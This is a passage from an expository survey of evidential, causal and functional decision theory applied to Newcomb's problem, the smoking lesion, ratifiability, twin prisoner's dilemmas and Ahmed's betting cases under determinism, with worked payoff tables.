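EDT uses the probability that the box is full given that the agent takes one box. This is usually defined by dividing by the probability of taking one box. Under the strong thesis the agent has no such probability, which seems to leave EDT unable to make a recommendation. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could have the conditional probability without having a probability for the act. Hájek, who rejects the strong thesis, independently prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic. If they are basic, an agent can be 99% confident that the box is full given one-boxing, and 1% confident given two-boxing, without any view about which it will do. EDT then still recommends taking one box.

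Rabinowicz notes that the thesis also extends to everything the act is evidence about. An agent that is 75% confident of taking one box should be 0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 74.5% confident that the opaque box is full. The calculation also works in reverse, so an agent with a probability for "full" could work out its probability for "one box". To be consistent, a defender of the strong thesis must therefore deny that the agent has any unconditional probability for the box's contents. Hájek counts this kind of result against the thesis, and notes that causal decision theory (CDT) may need such probabilities as well. But this does not change CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem, which does not depend on how likely the box is to be full.

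To make EDT recommend two boxes, we need a different claim, that the agent's choice is not evidence *for the agent* about anything in the past. Frank Ramsey said something like this about present volitions, and Price builds on it. If it is true, the two conditional probabilities are equal, and EDT recommends taking both boxes for the extra $1,000. But it is hard to see why the agent should accept it in Newcomb's problem, given the predictor's record with people who presumably also felt that their choice was open. Joyce accepts that the correlations are real evidence and thinks that EDT gives the wrong advice. He was replying to Jeffrey, who had come to think that agents in Newcomb's problem cannot see themselves as making free choices.

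### The tickle defence

Some evidentialists have tried to avoid the dispute by giving the agent more to observe. In the smoking case, an agent that values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10, and believes that all carriers and nobody else will get cancer, gets these expected utilities from EDT:

| What the agent has noticed | Probability of gene if it smokes | Probability of gene if it abstains | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
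| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 74% | 26% | −6.4 | −2.6 |
| An urge | 90% | 90% | −8 | −9 |
| No urge | 10% | 10% | 0 | −1 |

The first row is the standard objection to EDT: it tells people to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about their genes. The *tickle defence* replies that a real agent is in one of the other two rows. The defence goes as follows:

1. The gene affects smoking only by causing an urge.
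2. The agent can tell by introspection whether it has the urge.
3. Once it knows this, smoking or abstaining gives no further evidence about the gene.
4. EDT therefore recommends smoking, as CDT does.

In the third step, the urge *screens off* the act from the gene, meaning that once the agent knows about the urge, the act and the gene give no further evidence about each other. The defence leaves EDT's formula unchanged and puts the urge in the observation term.

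Given the table's values, EDT also has the awkward consequence that the agent should give up as much as 1.4 units of utility to avoid noticing its own urge, much as it would pay Schwarz's demon to keep the box closed. Before looking inward, the agent expects −2.6 if it abstains without looking, but an average of −4 if it looks, because it will then smoke whatever it finds. A defender can reply that people don't get to choose whether to notice a strong desire.

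A second problem is that an agent following the table smokes whether or not it has the urge, so the correlation in the population must come from people who decide in some other way. The philosopher Ellery Eells answered this by assuming that a common cause influences a *rational* person's act only through that person's beliefs and desires. For example, the gene might make smoking pleasant for carriers, while most other people find it unpleasant. Rational people would then smoke if they had the desire and abstain if they didn't, and anyone who knew their own desires would learn nothing more about the gene from the act. Eells called a proposition about one's own beliefs and desires a *metatickle*. It requires only self-knowledge, not a special sensation.

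### Does it work against a predictor?

Newcomb's problem would need a counterpart to the urge. Suppose the predictor detects the inclination people have when they first hear about the boxes, and that 80% of people with each inclination act on it. An agent that notices its own inclination then knows everything relevant that the predictor knew. Its act is no longer evidence about what the boxes contain, so EDT recommends taking both.

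But a predictor that knew only the agent's first inclination would be right only 80% of the time. One that is right 99% of the time must know more, perhaps because it has worked through the whole deliberation in advance. If it is also right 99% of the time about people who go against their first inclination, then even when an agent notices an inclination to one-box, the probability that the box is full is 99% if the agent takes one box and 1% if it takes both, so EDT still recommends one box.

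Jeffrey thought that the relevant beliefs and desires are those an agent has at the *end* of deliberation. These might well screen off the act from the prediction, since even an excellent predictor of decisions may know nothing about last-second slips. But by the time the agent can observe them, it has already made up its mind. If it observes its beliefs and desires early enough to guide the choice, it may miss what the predictor foresaw. This seems to me the main difficulty with extending the tickle defence from smoking to Newcomb's problem.

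### Ratifiability

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey distinguished deciding from acting. Someone who decides to take one box might still take both, through a slip or a change of heart. A decision is *ratifiable* if, given that the agent has made it, carrying it out has at least as high an expected utility as doing anything else. Jeffrey proposed that agents should make ratifiable decisions. In effect, the observation term now contains the agent's decision but not the act.

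Suppose that the predictor is right about 99% of decisions, and that slips give no further evidence about its forecast. Then the expected payoffs are:

| | Then takes one box | Then takes both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decides on one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Decides on both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Someone who has decided to take one box would do better to take both, so only the decision to take both is ratifiable. Ratifiability therefore gives the same answer as CDT using only conditional probabilities, with no explicit mention of causes.

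The proposal depends, however, on what the predictor forecasts. If the predictor also foresees slips, then taking both boxes after deciding on one is evidence that the opaque box is empty, and deciding on one box becomes ratifiable again. The proposal also works only if slips are possible. For an agent that always carries out its decisions, the probability of deciding on one box and taking both is zero, so the top right cell is undefined.

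In other problems, ratifiability gives no advice or questionable advice. Neither city is ratifiable in Death in Damascus if Death is a good enough predictor, because deciding on one is a reason to go to the other. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has another case, with a red, a green and a transparent box, of which the agent may take one:

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
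| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

With a near-perfect predictor, someone who decides on red would do better with green, and someone who decides on green would do better with the transparent box. Only the transparent box is ratifiable, but it pays £100, while people who take the red box usually leave with £120. An evidentialist could reasonably question the value of being able to endorse a decision afterwards if it predictably pays less.

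### Deliberation as learning

The metatickle and ratifiability proposals both concern the state in which deliberation ends, but they don't explain how an agent reaches it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled that process. The agent starts with a probability *p* of taking both boxes and uses it as evidence about the forecast, which affects how good each act looks. The agent then raises the probability of whichever act looks better, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. The model needs the act probabilities that Spohn and Levi reject.

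If the evidence the acts provide stays fixed at 99% and 1%, one-boxing always looks better and *p* falls towards zero. Skyrms built in Eells's idea by letting the gap between those two conditional probabilities shrink to nothing as the agent becomes certain of either act. Even then, the agent usually doesn't end up taking both boxes.

To see why, suppose for illustration that the gap is 3.92 × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.98 when the agent is evenly divided. One-boxing looks better as long as the gap exceeds EDT's usual threshold of 0.001. An evenly divided agent therefore leans further towards one box until *p* falls to about 1 in 3,900. If *p* fell further, two-boxing would look better and *p* would rise again. The agent stays there, almost sure of taking one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". It becomes certain of taking both boxes only if it starts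 out more than 99.97% sure that it will.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that Skyrms should have made the gap shrink with self-knowledge, which an agent can gain without becoming certain of its act. When Skyrms's agent stops deliberating, its act is still evidence about the contents, so by Eells's standard it has more to learn. Huttegger therefore lets the two conditional probabilities move towards each other throughout deliberation, whatever the value of *p*. If each round of reflection halves a gap of 0.98, the gap falls below 0.001 after ten rounds. Even an agent that leans heavily towards one box at first eventually becomes certain of taking both.

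The result holds for a wide class of such models. In the simplest one, the agent ends up thinking the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, which is a strange belief for a confident two-boxer. Huttegger shows that this comes from a simplifying assumption that the two conditional probabilities add up to one. Without it, the agent can end up certain that it will take both boxes and that the opaque one is empty.

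David Lewis had already objected to Eells that not everyone has this much self-knowledge. He granted that a fully rational agent could not face a Newcomb problem if rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise partly rational agents, who may not know before they act how strong their beliefs and desires are. Huttegger replies that CDT is also demanding, since it requires agents to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis, and that one should compare the best version of each theory.

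Huttegger's argument depends mostly on the assumption that the gap keeps closing. He accepts that this assumption can fail if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent can learn by reflecting. For one-boxing to be rational under EDT again, the predictor's accuracy only has to exceed the 50.05% cutoff after allowing for everything the agent knows about itself.

Huttegger says that an agent in this position does not act with *integrity*, by which he means that it does not regard its choice as resulting purely from its beliefs, its desires and the decision rule it accepts, but thinks that something hidden also affects what it does. This fairly describes an agent with an unconscious bias that the predictor can see. It fits less well if the predictor has worked through the same beliefs, desires and rule more quickly. In that case nothing hidden influences the choice,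 but while the agent is still undecided, the predictor knows something about the outcome that the agent doesn't.

Causal decision theorists may also believe that factors beyond their own reasons affect their choice. Their calculation does not rely on the correlation between the act and the boxes' contents, so they take both boxes either way. Huttegger says that in that case they may be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons.

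## At what point between character and act does the agent make its choice?

A predictor that works through an agent's reasoning in advance needs something to work from, such as the agent's character or, if the agent is a program, its code. Both exist before the prediction, while the act comes after it. The agent chooses somewhere in between, and the recommended act depends on whether a theory places the choice before or after the prediction. The sequence can be drawn as two chains of causes:

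- Character or code → decision rule → deliberation → act → payoff
- Decision rule → prediction → contents of the opaque box → payoff

A *decision rule* is a disposition to choose a certain act in a certain situation. The predictor detects the rule by some means and fills the boxes before the agent deliberates. The act and the prediction are correlated because both depend on the rule, not because either directly causes the other.

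### Two calculations on one graph

Suppose every agent always follows one of two rules, "take one box" or "take both", and the predictor correctly identifies which one 99% of the time. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to have either rule should think the opaque box is 50% likely to be full.

Intervening on the act doesn't change the rule or the prediction. The box is still 50% likely to be full, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. Intervening on the rule happens before the causal chains leading to the prediction and the act separate, so it changes both.

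| What the intervention sets | One box | Both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The act | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| The rule, which the act then follows | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| The rule to "one box", and then the act separately | $990,000 | $991,000 |

All three rows are causal calculations. The second row gives the same figures as evidential decision theory (EDT), because in this graph the rule is the only source of the correlation between the act and the contents. Intervening on the deliberation would give the same result as intervening on the act, since the contents of the boxes are already fixed by then.

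The last row describes an agent that has the better rule but breaks it at the last moment. An agent that always follows its rule can't do this, but the row shows that the best rule to have may not prescribe the best act to perform. Some philosophers think that evaluations of rules and of acts both matter to rationality, and that they simply conflict here.

Philosophers have used this framework to sort Newcomb-like problems by their payoff tables and by the causal structure that correlates the act with the state. They have also used it to sort decision theories by the point or points at which an intervention counts.

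Two problems can have the same payoffs but different causal structures. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a smoking problem in which smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The payoff table is the same as in Newcomb's problem, with "no cancer" in place of "full". But the lesion comes before the decision rule, so changing either the rule or the act doesn't remove it, and smoking is better by $1,000 whether we evaluate rules or acts.

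Two offers to a causal decision theorist illustrate the difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. The first, made before the predictor's forecast, would bind the agent to take one box. The second, made before the cancer spreads, would bind it not to smoke. The agent would gladly accept the first because it makes the million much more likely, but would refuse the second because it does nothing for its health.

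### Is deciding an intervention?

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act as though something had set it from outside, which doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the dispute depends on this point. They distinguished conditioning on an event from conditioning on an *action to bring about* that event.

Schwarz's blog post *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* explains the proposal that everyone can use Jeffrey's formula. An agent will take both boxes if it regards its choice as an intervention, like an act that an experimenter assigns, because it will then treat the choice as independent of what is in the box. It will take only one if it regards its choice as an ordinary event.

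The two camps would then agree about how to choose and disagree about what happens when a person decides. Stern quotes Glymour and Meek as attributing to the causal decision theorist the view that "when someone decides… an intervention occurs". He reports in *Decision and Intervention* (2019) that they took no stand on whether agents should see themselves as intervening. The proposal appeals to Stern because it would let causal decision theorists keep the truism that people should choose whatever they expect will leave them better off. His essay *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes intervening, very roughly, as making yourself act by means not caused by any of the other factors under consideration.

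Requiring a choice to be an intervention is demanding. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, raises the worry that upbringing, genes and personality dispose people to choose as they do. Schwarz likewise objects that a genuine choice need not be an intervention in the technical sense. The predictor's record is a further problem, because the predictor would do no better than chance if everybody's choice were an intervention. An agent that believes it is intervening therefore has to think of itself as an exception.

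The agent also has to be very sure that its choice is an intervention. Let *i* be its probability for this, and suppose that *i* is the same whichever act it chooses. If the choice is an intervention, the box is 50% likely to be full either way. If not, the box is 99% likely to be full given one-boxing and 1% likely given two-boxing. The overall gap between the two conditional probabilities is 0.98 × (1 − *i*). Jeffrey's formula favours taking both boxes only if this gap is below 0.001, which requires *i* to exceed about 99.9%.

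Even a true intervention may be evidence about the contents if the agent has what Stern calls "exotic evidence", which is evidence about something causally downstream of the act. Suppose the agent learns from a reliable message that the forecast will turn out to be correct. Whether the forecast is correct depends on both the act and the contents. If the agent then takes one box, it should expect to find the million, even if its character had no influence on the act. So even if we treat choices as interventions, we still need to ask what the agent has observed.

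As a different repair, Schwarz suggested treating acts as ordinary events and using a formula like Lewis's, with unconditional probabilities for the causal hypotheses. But in *IDT again*, he reports that Stern convinced him that things are not so easy.

### A decision made before the prediction

Wolfgang Spohn, who had argued that deliberating agents assign no probabilities to their own options, was an "ardent two-boxer" from 1976. He later came to think it was self-pitying for two-boxers to complain that the problem rewards irrationality. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box.

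He separates the decision, a whole mental state of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention, from the act, which the intention later causes. If the predictor can detect the decision, the decision is a common cause of the act and the prediction. An agent that chooses at this earlier point should decide to take one box, because that decision causes the million to be there.

Spohn finds the idea easier to see in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers a person $10,000 for forming the intention, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness and no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and the reward does not depend on whether the person drinks. By noon the person no longer has any reason to drink, so someone who foresees this seems unable to form the intention.

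According to Spohn, this reasoning describes someone who makes up their mind at noon, which is not what the scientist asked for. A person who has really decided before midnight also intends not to reconsider. That decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness. So the person should decide to drink, collect the money and drink the toxin without reconsidering.

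Newcomb's problem has the same two versions. In Eells's version, some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the decision. An agent that knows its own decision gets no further evidence from its act, so it should take both boxes. In Spohn's version, the unknown factor is the decision itself.

Spohn denies that this makes him an evidential decision theorist. If a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, he thinks a person with the desire should smoke, as CDT recommends. But if the *desire* causes cancer by some route other than smoking, he thinks a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. For Spohn, a correlation between an act and an outcome matters to the choice only when the decision behind the act causes the outcome.

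In Spohn's formal theory, deleting the decision from the graph leaves an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction. He calls this a "shadow arrow". It appears because the act and the prediction had a common cause that the smaller graph omits, and it does not represent backward causation.

An obvious difficulty is that an agent may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn answers that such an agent was committed to one-boxing all along, just by being rational, and that deliberation reveals the commitment. The commitment is like the many beliefs people hold without ever having considered them, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He concedes that this "may be the weak part" of his account. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a quite different conclusion.

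Neal's objection seems right about ordinary deliberation. If the agent merely discovers a commitment, its deliberation is closer to observing a decision than to making one. If it can still revise the commitment at that point, CDT recommends revising it and taking both boxes. Spohn rules out revision by counting the refusal to reconsider as part of being decided. That is reasonable in the toxin puzzle, where the scientist asks for a decision by a deadline, but nobody asks for one in Newcomb's problem.

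### Rules as variables

MacDermott and colleagues can place the choice earlier without claiming that the agent had already made up its mind. In their *mechanised* causal graphs, every ordinary variable has a mechanism, a second variable that determines how the first responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃. In Newcomb's problem, D̃ has arrows to D and to the mechanism of the prediction, so the graph doesn't need a separate variable for the agent's "predisposition".

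They classify decision theories along two axes. The first concerns the calculation. An *evidential* theory conditions, and a *causal* theory intervenes in an ordinary causal model. A *functional* theory intervenes in a "logical-causal" model, where changing the output of a procedure changes it wherever the procedure runs. On the second axis, an *updateful* theory evaluates acts given what the agent has observed, while an *updateless* theory evaluates decision rules without conditioning on the observation. This yields six theories:

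| Theory | Calculation | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Dilemma between copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDT | Condition on the act and the observation | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Set the act, given the observation | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Set the act in a logical-causal model, given the observation | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Condition on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
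| Updateless CDT | Set the rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Set the rule in a logical-causal model | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the transparent column, the theories divide along the second axis because the updateful ones take the visible contents as given. In the standard problem the agent has nothing to observe, so CDT and updateless CDT differ only in where they intervene. The first two rows of the earlier payoff table show this disagreement.

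The theories also require different evidence. To get the figures for updateless CDT, an experimenter could assign *rules* to people at random, rather than acts as for CDT. For updateless EDT, it would be enough to observe which rules people have and how much they win.

### This body, or every run of the procedure

The last column of the table covers the prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact replica, or twin, where two theories that agree about Newcomb's problem give different answers. Lewis compared the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's problem in 1979. The agent's cooperation corresponds to leaving the $1,000, and the twin's cooperation corresponds to the full box.

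MacDermott and colleagues describe a version in which the twins are programs with the same source code, and distinguish two ways of intervening on the agent's rule. A *physical* intervention changes what the code compiles into on the agent's own machine. The twin's rule stays the same, because the shared code is a common cause of both rules and neither rule affects the other. The agent should then defect for the extra $1,000, so updateless CDT defects. A *logical* intervention changes what the code compiles into in every case, so the twin's rule changes too, and the agent should cooperate.

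This suggests that the table's entry for updateless CDT in Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor examines. MacDermott and colleagues let the prediction depend on the agent's own rule. If the predictor instead read only the source code from which the rule is compiled, the prediction would branch off one step earlier. Updateless CDT, which chooses between rules, would then take both boxes, because a physical intervention on the rule would come too late to change their contents.

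In functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. For the purpose of choosing, the agent is that function wherever something runs it or accurately predicts it, so the agent is not tied to one place in the causal chain. In the twin dilemma, an FDT agent compares only $1,000,000 for joint cooperation with $1,000 for joint defection, because it does not consider cases where the same function gives different outputs for the same input.

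Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems which compute the same function *subjunctively depend* on it. For example, if a calculator displays 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, a working calculator on the other side of the globe will display the same number, even if its design is different. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision function, so the prediction and the choice depend on the same function. Errors in the model weaken this dependence without removing it. An FDT agent therefore takes one box. It also smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because a lesion does not model anybody's reasoning.

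FDT grew out of the theory in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), which represents the decision-maker as a computational process that may be correlated with other such processes. According to *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023), Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality" inspired the earlier theory.

FDT evaluates what happens at every run of a procedure, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that agents choose which procedure they have. This matters to their reply to the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They agree that a problem is unfair if it rewards agents for their decision procedure, since agents may have no say in that. Their example is a predictor that rewards anyone who picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet and punishes everyone else. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to the predicted act, and they argue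 that agents do have a say in what they do.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it makes little difference whether the agent is choosing for this run or for every run. MacDermott and colleagues point out that evidence about what you decide now is also evidence about what agents like you decide in such situations, and vice versa. An EDT agent therefore cooperates with a copy of itself on both the physical and the logical graph.

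### Which processes run the same procedure?

Applying FDT requires knowing which other processes share the agent's decision function, and it isn't clear that physical facts settle this. Take two pocket calculators that give the same answer for every sum whose result has at most eight digits. For longer results, one rounds and the other displays an error. Both give the same answer for 6,288 + 1,048, but whether they compute the same function depends on whether "the function" covers long sums. Either description fits the circuits. The same difficulty arises with people. A twin who weighs the same considerations in a different order, or gets bored sooner, arguably runs the same procedure under one description and a different procedure under another.

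A defender could reply that the agent doesn't need a general criterion of sameness. It only needs to judge whether the other process will match its output in the problem at hand, and the two calculators do match on the sum in question. The agent doesn't need to be certain, either. If the twin's choice depends on the same function as the agent's with probability *s*, and is otherwise fixed independently, cooperation has the higher expected payoff when *s* exceeds 0.001.

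This reply works better against uncertainty than against indeterminacy. If there is no fact about whether two processes run the same procedure, it is unclear what *s* is the probability of. The defender could define *s* as the probability that the outputs match, which is measurable. But a lesion can also match a person's choices very reliably, and FDT is supposed to treat lesions and predictors differently. A defender who relies on matching alone can't distinguish them and is left with a theory close to EDT.

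Another reply is that every theory needs a modeller to make such decisions. MacDermott and colleagues note that a causal graph has a definite meaning only when somebody has specified how to intervene on each variable and how to measure it. A causal decision theorist must also decide whether "act" means the agent's final intention or the movement of its hand. This is a fair point, but the two cases differ because an experiment can test a causal graph once the modeller has specified a physical intervention.

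No such test is known for a logical intervention. MacDermott and colleagues, who are sympathetic to FDT, say it has an "epistemic problem". We can imagine all instances of a program compiling differently, but nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to find out from observation and experiment what would follow. They think a solution would need something like a formal theory of logical causality.

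They suggest updateless EDT as an adequate substitute in the meantime. It needs only observed correlations and gives the same verdicts as FDT in all three problems in the table. They add that the two theories seem to differ only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. But smoking is one of the main cases Yudkowsky and Soares use to show that FDT improves on EDT, and Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses it as his running example because he finds it relatively uncontroversial. Updateless EDT will therefore satisfy someone who wants only FDT's verdicts on copies and predictors, but not someone who adopted FDT because it also recommends smoking.

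### What the predictor examines

The usual story specifies how often the predictor is right but not how it predicts. Wolpert and Benford argued in 2011 that the story is incomplete and describes two different games. In Neal's account of their paper, one game fixes how likely the forecast is to be right given each act, while in the other the forecast and the act are probabilistically independent. An agent in the second game should take both boxes by any standard.

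Neal replies that the second game leaves out the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, that the predictor has some skill. He is right that, in the usual story, the prediction and the act are not independent among the people who actually play. But they are independent in the experiment relevant to CDT, where someone sets the acts in a way the predictor could not foresee. Wolpert and Benford's two games can therefore be read as describing the observed population and the population under an intervention. Calling them different games doesn't tell the agent which one to use in its calculation.

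Talbott's *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) draws a different distinction, between standard problems, in which the predictor genuinely predicts the decision, and non-standard ones, in which it makes its forecast come true by interfering with the decision. Talbott argues that cases with a common cause, such as a gene that influences choices, are equivalent to the non-standard kind, and that causal and evidential theories, properly qualified, disagree only about the standard kind. If so, the smoking cases are poor guides to Newcomb's problem, and a causal decision theorist can't refute one-boxing just by pointing out that giving up smoking would be silly.

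Sjölander makes the agent's decision theory a variable in the graph and lets it influence the prediction. He asks which theory a policy-maker should promote, say through education, to maximise people's average payoff. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-box forecast if everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. If the forecaster is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, teaching CDT gains each person $1,000 and costs them $1,000,000 × Δ on average, so CDT is the better theory to teach if Δ is below 0.001.

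The predictor's accuracy does not determine Δ. Suppose two predictors have been equally accurate so far. One relies on age, sex and education, which happen to correlate closely with how people choose. Teaching everyone a new decision theory would change their choices but not this predictor's forecasts, so Δ would be zero. The other uses eye movements or neural activity, which a person's decision theory might affect, so Δ could be large.

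Sjölander ranks theories by what would happen if a policy-maker imposed them on a population, which does not directly settle what a person should do once the boxes are in front of them. A two-boxer can agree that schools should teach EDT if Δ is large and still take both boxes. Sjölander is open about this perspective and criticises other writers for ranking theories without stating any measure of performance.

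Neal starts with predictors that someone could build. Arif Ahmed has written that no real person has ever faced Newcomb's problem or ever will, even with a predictor that is right only 90% of the time. Neal disagrees, because EDT recommends taking one box even when the predictor is much less accurate, and someone could probably build such a predictor from ordinary statistical patterns in people's behaviour. He argues that the person in such a case should take both boxes.

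Neal's version of the problem gives the person ample time to think after the boxes have been filled. This excludes Peter Slezak's proposal to detect decisions from brain activity about 350 to 400 milliseconds before people become conscious of them, because the prediction would come after nearly all of the deliberation. Neal thinks that allowing less than half a second between the prediction and the choice is ridiculous, since any serious reasoning would have to come first and could influence the prediction.

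Neal argues that near-perfect prediction of a person would require simulating their thoughts, which is beyond present technology. If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulation would be conscious too, and a person thinking about the boxes could not tell whether they were the participant or the simulation. The simulated person's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so Neal concludes that even CDT recommends taking one box.

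Suppose there is one perfectly accurate simulation, and the person thinks they are equally likely to be the simulation or the participant. In either case, they want the participant to get as much money as possible. Taking one box then gains an expected 0.5 × $1,000,000 from the chance that they are the simulation and loses an expected 0.5 × $1,000 from the chance that they are the participant. One-boxing is therefore better by an expected $499,500, and this reasoning doesn't require logical causation. If the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several, Neal finds that choosing at random may be best.

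This argument depends on the predictor's method as well as its accuracy. Neal's participants are human, and simulating them in detail may well be the only way to predict them almost perfectly. A short program is easier to predict, because someone could read its code and prove what it will choose without running it or creating anything that deliberates. The program would then have no reason to suspect that it was the simulation.

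## What can an agent suppose when the past and the laws of nature fix its act?

If Newcomb's predictor cannot be wrong, an agent cannot take both boxes and find the million, or take one box and find nothing. An agent that is certain of this knows it will leave with $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both. Causal decision theory (CDT) still recommends taking both. If the agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, CDT values taking both at $501,000, but nearly all of that comes from a $1,001,000 payoff that the agent is certain it won't receive.

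Even people who normally favour two boxes may be tempted to take one when they are certain that the predictor is right. Teddy Seidenfeld objected that such a switch would be arbitrary, since an agent with complete confidence in the predictor shouldn't choose differently from one with slightly less. But an agent might be certain because it simply trusts the predictor completely, or because it knows that the past and the laws of nature rule out an error. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, argues that what matters is whether the agent thinks that facts beyond its influence settle its act, not whether it is certain about the predictor.

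Jordan Howard Sobel thought that an agent facing an infallible predictor has no decision to make, because it cannot consistently regard both acts as open. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that by this reasoning nobody who believed in determinism could ever see themselves as facing a decision, since if determinism is true, there is always something like an infallible predictor in the background. Pruss (2010), in *causal decision theory and determinism*, accepts a conclusion of this kind. He holds that a causal decision theorist tries to estimate the value of each act given everything causally upstream of the choice, and that in a deterministic world one of the two values is undefined.

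### A bet on one's own past

Arif Ahmed turned this difficulty into an argument against CDT that needs no predictor. The case is called "Betting on the Past" and opens the chapter on deterministic cases by Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The agent must take one of two bets on a proposition P, which says that the past state of the world determined it to take Bet 2. In the version that Kment discusses, the agent is certain of determinism and the stakes are:

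| | P is true | P is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Bet 1 is better by $9 whether P is true or false. If the agent's probability for P is *p*, CDT values Bet 1 at 11*p* − 1 dollars and Bet 2 at 11*p* − 10 dollars, so it recommends Bet 1 whatever *p* is. But if the agent takes Bet 1, the past determined that it would, so P is false and the agent loses $1. If the agent takes Bet 2, P is true and the agent wins $1, so evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends Bet 2. Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* concludes that CDT "stands refuted", because it prefers a bet the agent is certain to lose to one the agent is certain to win.

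P is hard to place on either side of the agent boundary. It concerns the past and the laws, which the agent cannot influence, so it meets the causal decision theorist's test for a state. But each column of the table also entails an act, and Savage's acts are well defined only if every state leaves open which act the agent performs. The contents of the box in Newcomb's problem meet both conditions, while P meets only the first. "Apart from the act" can therefore mean causally apart, so that the agent cannot influence the state, or logically apart, so that the state does not entail an act. Likewise, an agent that somehow observed P would be observing the distant past and, by implication, its own act.

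Describing the facts more finely doesn't remove the difficulty. Kment conjoins the laws first with yesterday's complete state of the universe, then with tomorrow's. Under determinism, the two conjunctions are true in exactly the same possible worlds. Yet the agent can't influence the first, while the second may describe effects of its decision. So whether an agent can influence a fact depends on what the fact is about, and not only on the possible worlds in which it holds.

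The table can also have different columns. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* discusses a bet on an ancient state H, which would determine Bet 2 under a particular set of laws L. If the agent is certain of L, the columns could be "L holds" and "L fails". When L holds, Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 wins $1, so Bet 2 is better. McNamara notes that Ahmed accepts this kind of table as equally accurate. A causal decision theorist can reject the accuracy table in Newcomb's problem because the choice influences whether the predictor is right, but can't reject this table on the same grounds, because nobody's choice influences the laws.

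### Small miracles

CDT's answer depends on what would have been true if the agent had acted differently. Under determinism, a different act is incompatible with the actual past and laws taken together, so the supposition has to change at least one of them. The agent controls neither the past nor the laws, but together they entail its act, which it does seem to control. The facts outside an agent's control are therefore "not closed under logical consequence" (Schwarz 2014, *Decision-making under determinism*).

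David Lewis proposed a compromise for judging what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. He considered worlds that match the actual one until shortly before the act, when a small event, which he called a small miracle, violates the actual laws just enough to bring about the different act. After that, everything follows those laws again.

This method gives causal decision theorists the answer they want in Newcomb's problem. The predictor filled the boxes well before the miracle, so the contents would have been the same whichever act the agent performed. But in Betting on the Past, the method also treats P as unchanged whichever bet the agent takes, so it leads to Bet 1.

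Ahmed's companion case, "Betting on the Laws", exploits the miracle itself. The agent is very confident that a certain deterministic system L is the true system of laws. It wins $1 for affirming L if L is true, or for denying L if L is false. It seems obvious that it should affirm L, but CDT with small miracles permits it to deny L:

1. Suppose that L is true and the agent affirms it, which wins the dollar.
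2. If the agent had denied L, a small miracle would have occurred.
3. L would then have been false, so the denial would have won the dollar too.
4. Denying L would therefore win in every case where affirming it would.

Suppose the agent is 95% confident of L and equally likely to affirm or deny it, whether or not L is true. Affirming would win only if L is true and the agent does in fact affirm it, which has a probability of 47.5%. Denying would win in the same cases, and also in the 5% of cases where L is false. CDT therefore gives denial a 52.5% chance of winning, even though the agent is 95% confident that if it denies L, the denial will be false.

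Ahmed's two cases are objections to holding the past fixed and to letting the laws be broken, respectively. A natural response is to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. On the philosopher Cian Dorr's account, worlds where the agent acts differently obey the actual laws throughout and share the actual world's large-scale history, but differ from it in microscopic detail. This account gives sensible answers in both cases. It also seems to preserve two-boxing, because the contents of the box are part of the large-scale history.

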